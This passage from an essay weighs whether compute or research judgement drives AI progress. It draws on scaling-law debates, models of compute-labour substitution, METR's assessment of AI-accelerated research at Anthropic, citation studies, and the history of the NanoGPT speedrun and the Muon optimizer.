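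The examples also have a selection problem, since AlexNet, the transformer and a few other small experiments are remembered because they worked. An estimate of the compute needed to find such an idea would have to include the compute used on all the ideas that failed in the same years, at Google and elsewhere. Since 2017, the standard for a convincing result has also risen along with the hardware. A new architecture now has to beat transformers that many people have spent years tuning.

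Sutskever limits his claim to the search for new paradigms. If everyone works within the same paradigm, he says, compute becomes one of the big differentiators, and having much more of it helps to build the best system.

Sara Hooker, who has worked at Google DeepMind and led research at the AI company Cohere, doubts that bigger models are always better. She raised the question in her 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* and argued in a later one, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, that they aren't. Smaller models now often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. She attributes much of the progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as training on examples of instructions and answers, distillation, having the model reason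 in steps before answering, and giving it documents to consult. She also points out that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training error, and that performance on actual tasks is much less regular.

Hooker thinks this is good news for people without large clusters. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) quotes her as writing that computer scientists' work is "interesting again" because gains from compute have become less reliable.

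In each pair of models compared, the small model is newer. The comparisons therefore show that methods and data improved quickly over a year or two, which also fits the catch-up view, but not that a small model beats a large one of the same date. A model with fewer parameters also doesn't necessarily take much less compute to train, because a developer can train it on far more text. And Llama-3 8B came from Meta, which has more compute than nearly anyone else.

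Hooker has since narrowed the claim. In a 2026 conference talk, *Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, she accepted that frontier models remain large. Her prediction was that labs won't quadruple the size of their pre-trained models again under the current architecture, and that they will get more from spending compute in other ways. She had said much the same in February to Kahn, in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, when she announced a startup, Adaption Labs, that aims to build cheaper and more adaptable models. She has money riding on the prediction, as Sutskever does on his. (So do the companies that sell scale.)

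Even if Hooker is right about pre-training, it doesn't follow that compute matters less. Labs have moved compute into running models for longer and into reinforcement learning, which Sutskever believes may now use more than pre-training does. Hooker argues that inference is easier to distribute than pre-training because it can run on scattered chips rather than thousands in one building. That should help small groups, but the largest inference runs are also very expensive. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that OpenAI used about ten thousand agents and 130 billion output tokens on a single proof about the equations of fluid flow, which would have cost a customer several million dollars or more at list prices.

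The ideas view is also about judgement, which researchers often call taste. It means knowing which ideas are worth testing and how to interpret the results. Sutskever has said that he looks for ideas that are simple and elegant and draw on the right features of the brain, and that when several of these qualities come together he becomes confident before he has much data. This confidence matters when an experiment fails, because a wrong idea and a bug in the code can produce the same result. A researcher with a strong, well-founded view of the idea will keep debugging when someone with no prior view would drop it.

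Some kinds of judgement are easier to replace than others. Karpathy's overnight agent beat his own tuning by trying more settings. Hooker's company, Adaption, sells something similar, and in its internal tests an automated system that searched over data and settings together did better than the company's research staff. Hooker estimates that fewer than 5,000 people know how to train frontier models at scale, and describes much of what they know as configuration knowledge passed from one practitioner to another. If Adaption's result holds up elsewhere, this valued kind of expertise is available to anyone who can afford a long enough search. Choosing the question and deciding whether a failure is a bug may be harder to automate, though researchers have less evidence about those.

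### The catch-up view

On the catch-up view, money buys better AI at any given time, but the advantage doesn't last. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) set out the most explicit version in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They use "meek" to describe models trained or run on a small budget.

Their argument depends on diminishing returns. In the scaling laws they use, each doubling of compute lowers a model's prediction error by less than the one before. Meanwhile, chips improve and better algorithms get more out of each operation, which helps every lab. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8, so a fixed budget buys the equivalent of about 3.9 times as much training each year. A rich lab gets these gains and also raises its spending. But because it already uses more compute, its extra spending reduces error by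 less and less, and in their formal model the gap in error first widens and then closes.

The gap closes faster for people who only want to use a good model, since the price of running one has fallen much more quickly than the price of training one. They assume the price of running a model falls ninefold each year, the slowest of the estimates they had. They suggest that having more capital may not be enough for anyone to keep a large advantage. According to *Why "Meek," Low-Budget Models Could Soon Match High-Budget Performance* (2026), a summary from Thompson's own institute, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the biggest advantages of very large training budgets may already have come.

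Sutskever argued that when one company makes an advance, the others scramble and produce something similar, and competition then pushes prices down. He expects this to continue even if the next advance is a secret, because outsiders who didn't know how the company had done it would still know that it was possible, "and that is information."

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge several reasons their argument might fail. Their curve describes a model learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Models now also learn by reinforcement learning and from data that other models generate, which changes what they are learning, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether returns diminish in the same way. A tiny difference in average error can also hide a large difference in ability. Very little text consists of arithmetic, so a model that has learned arithmetic will have an average error only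 slightly below that of one that hasn't. In competitive settings, a small edge can decide who wins. Their data on actual models is mixed. Cheap models have come close to the best ones on a standard test, but among open-weight models the gap between small and large ones looks constant or growing.

Another difficulty in applying the argument to research is that it concerns how good a group's models are, and a group can have good models without being the first to discover anything. If a university always has what the labs had a year ago, each lead is temporary, but the university is still a year behind. That may be good enough for a group that wants to use AI to study proteins, but it is worse for one that wants to invent the next training method, because the labs will already have done most of the obvious experiments at that level. Whether this matters depends partly on how many of those results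 the labs publish.

### Many tries against better judgement

Simple arithmetic helps show what these views disagree about. Suppose each idea a group tests has a 5% chance of working, and the tests are independent. The chance that all *n* ideas fail is 0.95^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^*n*. That is 40% with 10 tests and 99.996% with 200.

If a second group picks its ideas more carefully, so that each has a 20% chance of succeeding, ten tests give at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The first group would need about 44 tests to do as well.

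| Chance that each idea works | Ideas tested | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 10 | 89% | 2 |
| 5% | 44 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 5% | 200 | 99.996% | 10 |
| 20% | 200 | Almost 100% | 40 |

Someone who holds the ideas view can point out that being four times as good at picking ideas is worth slightly more than having four times the compute, and requires no extra spending on chips. Further tests also add less and less to the chance of finding a good idea. If each idea has a 5% chance of success, 59 tests give a 95% chance of at least one success, so the other 141 of a lab's 200 tests raise that chance by less than 5 percentage points.

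A defender of the resource view would point to the last column. Good ideas in AI often add up, since a better optimizer and a better way to filter data both improve the same model. When they do, the lab with 200 tests has ten improvements and the careful group has two. To match the lab's chance of at least one success with only 10 tests, the careful group would need ideas that work 64% of the time, and nobody picks that well. The lab can also hire people with equally good judgement, which would give it 40 successes.

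The gap in the previous section was 240 to 1 rather than 20 to 1, so a lab researcher can test 2,400 ideas for every 10 that an academic tests. If 5% of ideas work, the lab gets 120 successes on average, and an academic who never picked a bad idea would still get only 10. But if good ideas are much rarer, judgement can help more. Suppose only one idea in a thousand works when people pick without much thought. Then 2,400 tests give a 91% chance of at least one success, about the same as 10 tests by someone whose ideas work 20% of the time. So the value of judgement depends on how rare good ideas are, and nobody has measured that well.

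On the catch-up view, the lab's lead in this example is worth less than it looks, because reproducing a result takes far fewer tests than finding it. At 5% per idea, a lab needs 20 tests on average to get its first success. If it then publishes the result, or rivals can tell roughly what it did, a rival with an 80% chance of reproducing it at each attempt needs only 1.25 tests on average. Falling costs also help other groups catch up. If a group can afford 10 tests today and its budget goes 3.9 times as far each year, it can afford 200 equivalent tests in a little over two years, although by then the lab will be testing something else.

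All of this depends on assumptions that may well be false, the most important being that ideas succeed or fail independently. Suppose all of a lab's ideas are variations on one approach, and there is a 50% chance that the whole approach is a dead end. If it isn't, each idea has a 10% chance of working, which keeps the average at 5%. Now even 200 tests give only about a 50% chance of a success, because half the time nothing could have worked. A small group that tries ten unrelated approaches, once each, has a 40% chance, which is nearly as good with a twentieth of the tests. The lab would almost certainly succeed if it spread its own tests over the same ten approaches, so small groups have this advantage only if the labs really do all work on the same things, as Sutskever says they did in the years of scaling. When Patel asked what would be gained from making copies of him, Sutskever answered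 that there would be diminishing returns, because you want people who think differently. The same problem could affect a thousand agents that all run on one model.

The example also assumes that a test gives the right answer. Suppose that one bad idea in 20 looks good by luck. Ten of the lab's 200 ideas work, and 9 or 10 of the other 190 appear to. About half of the lab's apparent successes are therefore false, and it has to repeat the tests to find out which. The careful group has two real successes and, on average, 0.4 false ones. The repeats take little compute if the runs are small, but a lot if they need large models. They also take a lot of staff time if a person has to read and understand each result, which was the problem that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into. Tests can also miss good ideas. If half the good ideas fail because of a bug and the careful group gives up on them, its success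 rate falls from 20% to 10%, and its chance of at least one success in 10 tests falls from 89% to 65%.

Finally, the example treats every test as the same size. In the optimizer study described earlier, the six largest runs used more compute than all the others combined. A small group may be able to run ten small tests but no large ones. If the benefit of an idea appears only in a large model, that group has almost no chance of discovering it, however good its judgement.

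### Where the views part

Much of the argument comes down to facts that researchers can at least partly measure.

**How much extra compute increases research output.** Supporters of the resource view expect output to keep rising roughly in proportion to compute, while supporters of the ideas view expect it to level off unless the supply of ideas rises too. Economists describe this difference using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute and researchers' effort substitute easily, a lab can make up for a shortage of good people with more compute, and a group with good people can get by with few chips. If they don't, whichever is scarcer limits output.

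The ideas view holds only if small experiments fairly often indicate what will happen in large models, since otherwise a clever group with four GPUs could not show that it is right. This depends on how often the ranking of two methods changes with model size. People who defend small experiments often cite Muon, an optimizer that researchers first developed on small models.

**The role of tokens.** If agents can supply good ideas as well as labour, a large token budget replaces some of the judgement that the ideas view relies on. But if they mostly produce more results for people to sort through, good judgement becomes more valuable as tokens get cheaper. Which of these happens probably differs between theory, where a computer can often check a proof, and experiments that need GPU time.

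**How long a lead lasts.** The catch-up view is right only if followers close the gap faster than the leaders reopen it. The usual test case is Chinese developers, who have had less access to the best chips than their American rivals. The evidence to look at is how many months they lag, whether that lag is shrinking, and how much of their catching up depends on distilling the leaders' models. A follower that relies on distillation can get close but would struggle to get ahead.

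**Whether compute can make up for missing data.** Pre-training uses public text that every group can get, but the supply is limited. If labs can use compute to create useful new data, by generating it or by training models on problems with checkable answers, then running out of text won't stop the richest groups, and their advantage may grow. If some data can only come from patients, laboratories or experts, a hospital with few GPUs may have data that a frontier lab cannot produce, however many GPUs it has.

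## How much more research extra compute buys

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input, such as compute, can stand in for another, such as researchers' effort, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied it to AI companies. In their version, research output F depends on two inputs:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

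K is the compute a company uses for research, and L is research effort by people or AI agents. The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters. If K and L both start at 1, 1% more compute yields about γ% more research. The elasticity of substitution is σ (sigma), and ρ (rho) is shorthand that keeps the formula readable. Doubling both inputs doubles the output.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and AI agents multiply a lab's research effort by ten while its compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), about 1.8 times what it was. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and output becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², about 4.3 times what it was. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas, and output rises by a factor of √10, about 3.2.

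With equal weights, it makes no difference which input grows, so the table also applies to someone who gets more compute without more effort. The table includes a factor of 240, the middle estimate given earlier of how much more compute a lab researcher has than an academic with four A100s.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output from 10 times one input | Output from 240 times one input | Most that one input can ever add |
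|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.99 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 15 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 68 times | No limit |

Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The ceiling for complements also depends on γ, the weight on compute. If academics are so short of compute that γ is 0.8 for them, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is 5 times rather than 2.

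### What AI companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI systems could speed up AI research without any new chips. In their model, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same hardware, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Algorithms improve at a rate of θ × A^φ × F^λ, where A is the current quality of the algorithms, F is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for the waste when many researchers work in parallel, and φ captures whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve.

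If σ is above 1, this loop can produce runaway growth on its own as long as φ + λ is also above 1. If σ is below 1, compute caps the gain from extra effort, and runaway growth needs φ above 1. But if φ were above 1, human researchers could already have set off runaway growth without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The estimates of σ come from how companies responded to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to pay, a company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will buy more compute per employee, and σ determines how much more. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a company with σ = 2.58 buys six times as much compute per employee, and one with σ = 0.5 buys only 1.4 times as much.

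Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Headcounts came from the data provider PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other staff. Pay came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu used rental rates for compute prices and Epoch AI's estimates for the compute used to train models.

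The analysis has two versions. The raw-compute version uses the formula above. The frontier-experiment version replaces K with the number of training runs near the size of the company's largest models that its research compute could support, on the assumption that useful experiments get larger as models do.

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
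| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences on pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Compute and effort are strong substitutes in the raw-compute version but nearly perfect complements in the frontier-experiment version, where more effort achieves almost nothing without more large experiments.

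An invented company shows how the same history can give both answers. Over some years its pay per employee doubles and the price of an operation falls by 90%, so compute becomes 20 times cheaper relative to pay. The company responds by buying 1,000 times as much compute per employee, which gives a σ of about 2.3. But if its largest model also needs 1,000 times as much compute as before, each employee can run the same number of frontier experiments as at the start, even though each experiment now costs 50 times as much relative to pay, so σ is zero when measured in frontier experiments.

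Neither result is solid. The raw-compute estimate drops to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. The frontier-experiment estimate has a more basic weakness, which is that they had no figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments a company can run, as they acknowledge, so little except headcount varies in the regression. Denain and Wu's later work suggests that the ratio was far off, since they estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

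Models from 2026 treat the question more carefully but still leave it open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for final training, and treats each, along with human labour and data, as a possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu's finding that experimental compute could be a strong complement to labour, but its model omits that bottleneck and focuses on when AI effort can replace human effort.

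### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Better evidence would come from inside a lab, and METR gathered some for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

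METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

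METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called that figure very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, as Lorica (2026) also reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It also found that AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training.

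Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid revealing details "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on whether compute or effort is scarce, but the public cannot check it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between improving capabilities and safety work.

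Still, the headline figure allows a rough calculation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, treats a model's capability as training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If only software progress speeds up, it must more than double for overall progress to double. For example, if software and training compute used to contribute equally, software must now improve three times as fast. Cotra assumes that software progress has sped up two to three times. In a Cobb-Douglas model that weights researchers' effort and experiment compute equally and holds that compute fixed, researchers' effort must then rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Because each improvement is harder to find than the last, Cotra thinks the figure today may be about ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up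 that Anthropic staff informally report.

The same calculation fails if compute and effort are strong complements. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, extra effort with fixed compute can at most double research output, so software progress could not speed up 2.5 or 3 times unless experiment compute grew too. If σ is close to zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiment version, extra effort alone could barely speed it up. If METR is right about both the pace and the cause, either compute and effort substitute for each other more easily than these values of σ imply, or Anthropic also gave its researchers a lot more compute.

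Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reasons that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%, not 80%, so rules limiting R&D compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

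This does not contradict METR's statement about training compute, because R&D compute also includes experiments. A large increase is also plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total compute grew nearly sixfold during 2025. But part of the dispute may be about classification. If better agents are the reason the extra experiments are worth running, the experiments could be counted as an effect of either AI or compute.

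Kwa (2026), a METR note from July, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and estimates the effect on research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas calculation implies that each researcher's output rises to √8, or 2.8, times its earlier level. The result barely changes if coding and other work are treated as complements or substitutes. Under Greenblatt's formula, the overall pace of research then rises to only 1.8 times its earlier level, because compute hasn't changed. Doubling the pace would require each researcher to produce 3.5 times as much.

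Kwa's figure could be too high, since AI agents write longer code for the same job and researchers now write some code that isn't worth much. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. His note also includes the simplest estimate of how much extra compute helps. Compute is tripling each year, and at an exponent of 0.45 that alone multiplies research input by about 1.6. By the same formula, a lab researcher with 240 times an academic's compute would get about 12 times as much done. The exponent is an assumption, though, and at σ = 0.5 the lab researcher would get close to twice as much done.

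### What published papers show

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* uses a much larger sample, though of a different kind of output, with 13,921 papers from the three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. The researchers used a language model to extract the type and number of GPUs from each paper, after checking it against 400 papers they had labelled by hand. They multiplied the number of GPUs by each chip's peak speed to get what they call GPU capability. Where a paper listed several setups, they used the largest.

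Only 5,360 papers, or 38.5%, gave both the type and number of GPUs. Among papers with usable figures from 2020 to 2023, the top 20% each year by GPU capability had 84–90% of the total capability but only 27–32% of the citations. If citations were unrelated to GPU capability, that group would have had about 20% of them, so more compute was associated with a small advantage. In the same group, 14.5% of papers were among the most-cited tenth for their year and conference, compared with 9.1% of the others.

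Papers with more GPUs differ in other ways, so the researchers adjusted for topic, year, conference, team size and number of organisations. After these adjustments, ten times the GPU capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank among papers on the same topic in the same year. A paper otherwise in the middle would rank at about the 53rd or 54th percentile. If the relationship held for a factor of 240, the gain would be about 8 points. Adding GPU capability to the model explained only 0.4% more of the variation in rank, and with a different way of ranking citations the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

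The effect looks larger in raw citations than in citation rank. In one model, ten times the capability went with 61% more expected citations. Both results can hold because a few papers collect a very large number of citations, which barely affects their rank. So compute may matter most for the rare paper that becomes very widely known. The number of GPUs was also a more consistent predictor than how new they were. Ten times as many GPUs went with 1.7 times the odds of winning an award.

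*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined a field where compute should matter more, that of large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. It identified 5,889 papers on these models accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, the same number as the typical academic in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues. The average was 46 because a few papers used far more.

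Papers with more GPUs had a higher chance of acceptance and more citations. Citations were only modestly related to the number of GPUs and more closely related to total computing speed. Higher total speed was also associated with more papers, mainly among companies. Hao and colleagues say that reputation, institutional resources and researchers' networks probably account for part of these relationships.

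Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors, covering 312 papers, and found that published GPU counts are often wrong as well as missing. For 140 papers, they could compare the published count with the one the author gave them. In 46% of these cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper listed, and in 15% fewer. Some authors had not counted experiments that didn't make it into the paper, and others had used several setups and listed only the main one.

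### Why these findings can all be true

A weak link between GPUs and citations does not show that compute adds little to AI capabilities. Citation ranks compare papers with each other, so they don't measure progress that all groups make together. If every group got ten times the compute and all their models improved, the average rank would stay at the 50th percentile. Useful papers can also require little compute. A new test for chatbots might attract thousands of citations without making any model better. Adjusting for topic also removes some of compute's effect from the estimate, because having more compute lets a group work on topics that need a lot of it. In the language-processing papers, research on AI agents and code models used far more GPU capability than research on syntax.

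Records of GPU use are also poor. Some papers give no figures, and those that do rarely report running time in a comparable way, so four GPUs running for a day count the same as four running for a year. Random errors like these usually make a measured relationship look weaker than it is. Papers that use a commercial model through the internet may list no GPUs, even though the company selling access used many to run it.

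Finally, the most compute-intensive research is mostly unpublished. Even in 2025, only 12% of the language-processing papers that gave a GPU count reported nine or more GPUs, so the data contain little about research that uses hundreds or thousands. Labs run experiments at that scale but often keep the results secret, since a training method is worth more when rivals can't copy it. Such a method can greatly improve a lab's models without ever being cited. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment was of this kind.

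## Whether results from small experiments hold at large scale

A university group can compare two training methods on small models within days. The result is useful to a frontier lab only if the method that works better on small models also works better on models thousands of times larger. It often does, but researchers have documented several cases in which the ranking reverses.

### How a small test can pick the wrong method

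Every training method's error falls as compute grows, but the rate can differ between methods. Suppose the old method's error is C^−0.10 and the new method's is 1.2 × C^−0.14, where C is the compute for one run, in the units of the optimizer study described earlier. Both formulas leave out the error that no amount of training can remove, since some text is unpredictable. At C = 1, the new method's error is 20% higher, but it falls faster as compute grows.

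| Compute for one run | Old method's error | New method's error | New method compared with old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.200 | 20% worse |
| 4 | 0.871 | 0.988 | 14% worse |
| 16 | 0.758 | 0.814 | 7% worse |
| 64 | 0.660 | 0.670 | 2% worse |
| 256 | 0.574 | 0.552 | 4% better |
| 16,384 | 0.379 | 0.308 | 19% better |

The curves cross at about 95 units, just beyond the optimizer study's largest run of 64. A researcher who tested only the smallest model would drop the new method. Someone who ran all four sizes could see the gap closing and guess that a crossing was near, if the measurements were precise enough. At 16,384 units, a lab that kept the old method would need nearly eight times as much compute to match the new one. A lab could also make the opposite mistake and switch from the new method to the old one, which does better in every small test but worse in large models.

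The better training choice can reverse over a small change in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) looked at how many times to repeat a limited body of text during training. On text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower error than 24 for a model with 35 million parameters, but 24 was clearly better at 80 million parameters.

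Results from a small model don't always hold better at a nearby size than at a more distant one. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) compared nine settings for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, across five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. One setting was best at both 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. On the paper's combined measure, it scored 0.997 below the best setting at 4 billion but only 0.287 below at 8 billion.

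### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error on a set of web text as fast as possible, using eight H100s. Entrants start from a model with 124 million parameters. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, a run at the current record speed costs about 40 cents. Progress in the contest is therefore a good measure of what people can find with little compute.

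In April 2026 METR published a study of the NanoGPT speedrun's history. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Each record comes with its code changes and a description, and often with links to the papers behind the idea. A METR researcher used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help review the records and rate each idea as shallow, moderate, deep or a breakthrough. Shallow changes included upgrading a library or adjusting a setting. Moderate ones adapted a method in a way that took expertise, and deep ones were new ideas or unexpected borrowings from elsewhere. Breakthroughs were new research that others adopted widely.

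Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster. Record 12, for example, gained 30% mostly by switching to a newly released attention library. Because speedups multiply, deeper changes contributed only about a 1.5-fold gain.

METR also classified the ideas by where they came from. Techniques imported directly from papers or libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ones 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, because the entrants were still catching up with published research, but a third of the later records were.

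The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the public record contains only the ideas that worked. A speedup in the contest is also weak evidence of an idea's value elsewhere, because entrants train a 124-million-parameter model and frontier models are about a thousand times larger or more. The shallow changes may have given most of the 21-fold gain partly because they fit this one model and machine so well.

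Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. The agents were specialised systems from Hiverge AI, Intology, Aster Lab and Dualverse AI, and METR rated all four records shallow or moderate. Dualverse's system found that compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings for months. So agents could already make improvements that passed a public check.

The four records do not show that agents have shallower ideas than people. About two thirds of the later records were imported or adapted, so four chosen at random would all be of that kind about one time in five. Nobody disclosed how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them. The relevant ideas may also have been in the underlying models' training data.

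### Muon, from a small contest to trillion-parameter models

Keller Jordan and colleagues developed Muon, the optimizer that defenders of small experiments often cite. It was the only invention among the first 20 records.

A language model keeps most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices, and training produces a correction for each matrix after every batch of text. AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers use, rescales each number in the correction separately, while Muon adjusts the whole matrix at once. A correction is a sum of patterns of change, and a few are usually much stronger than the rest, which would keep the model learning in the same few directions. Muon makes all the patterns about equally strong before applying the correction.

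In mathematical terms, a correction M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists the strengths of the patterns, and Muon replaces it with something close to UVᵀ. Computing U, Σ and V exactly is slow, so Muon uses a shortcut built from matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. The shortcut has the effect of applying this formula to every strength x, usually five times in a row:

f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

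Patterns with starting strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 all finish at about 0.7, so a pattern that began 100 times weaker than the strongest ends up about equal to it.

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Muon* that their optimizer let a model learn over 30% more from the same amount of text and added less than 3% to the running time. Jordan didn't trust the usual evidence for new optimizers and said "I only trust speedruns," according to the speedrun contributor varunneal.

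In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, a report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that the contest version of Muon lost some of its advantage as they trained larger models on more text. Some parameters kept growing until they strained the number format the chips were using, and adding weight decay fixed this. The size of Muon's corrections also depended on each matrix's shape and was too small for large matrices, so the team rescaled the corrections.

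In tests on five models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, Muon with both changes needed about 52% as much compute as AdamW to reach the same error. Moonshot then used it to train the 16-billion-parameter Moonlight, and later used a variant for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, used Muon to train GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5, according to the developers of PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library.

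A rough cost calculation shows which of these steps a small group could have done. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Liu and colleagues showed the problem of growing parameters on a model with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, or about 4.8 × 10^20 operations. At the chip speed and price used earlier, that is about 530 chip-hours, or $1,100. Four A100s could do it in around 18 days. Moonlight used 5.7 trillion tokens, and about 2.2 billion of its parameters were active for each one. By the same calculation, it took about 85,000 chip-hours and $170,000, and would have taken four A100s nearly eight years.

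So a university could have found and fixed this fault, though Moonshot may have noticed it first in larger runs. But a university could not have shown that the fix was enough for a model of Moonlight's size, let alone Kimi K2's.

### How much Muon saves

Later work suggests that Muon saves less than the 52% figure implies. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer carefully. Changing only the learning rate made a commonly used AdamW baseline up to twice as fast. Muon and similar optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

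A different benchmark, published around the same time, ranked Muon below two refinements of AdamW. Wen and colleagues think the main cause was batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update to its weights. The other team used one to eight H100s, on which small batches can make sense. Wen and colleagues used Google chips equivalent to about 12 H100s and larger batches, which suit Muon better. The best optimizer can therefore depend on the amount of hardware, even for models of the same size.

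The trend with size also depends on the version of the method. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again found about a 10% speedup for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but a variant that keeps the norm of each weight matrix fixed was 20–30% faster than AdamW, and its lead grew with longer training. The variant also beat AdamW on an 8-billion-parameter model, though the researchers had picked both optimizers' settings by hand.

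Moonshot's software and model architecture may explain some of its success with Muon. According to *Dion3* (2026), the software happened to store data in a way that suited Muon, and the architecture split most of the model into small matrices that took little compute to process. Other developers may need more engineering to get the same benefit.

### Methods that pay off more at scale

Muon is a modest improvement by historical standards. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which methods that gain came from. (Gundlach also led the work on low-budget models described earlier.)

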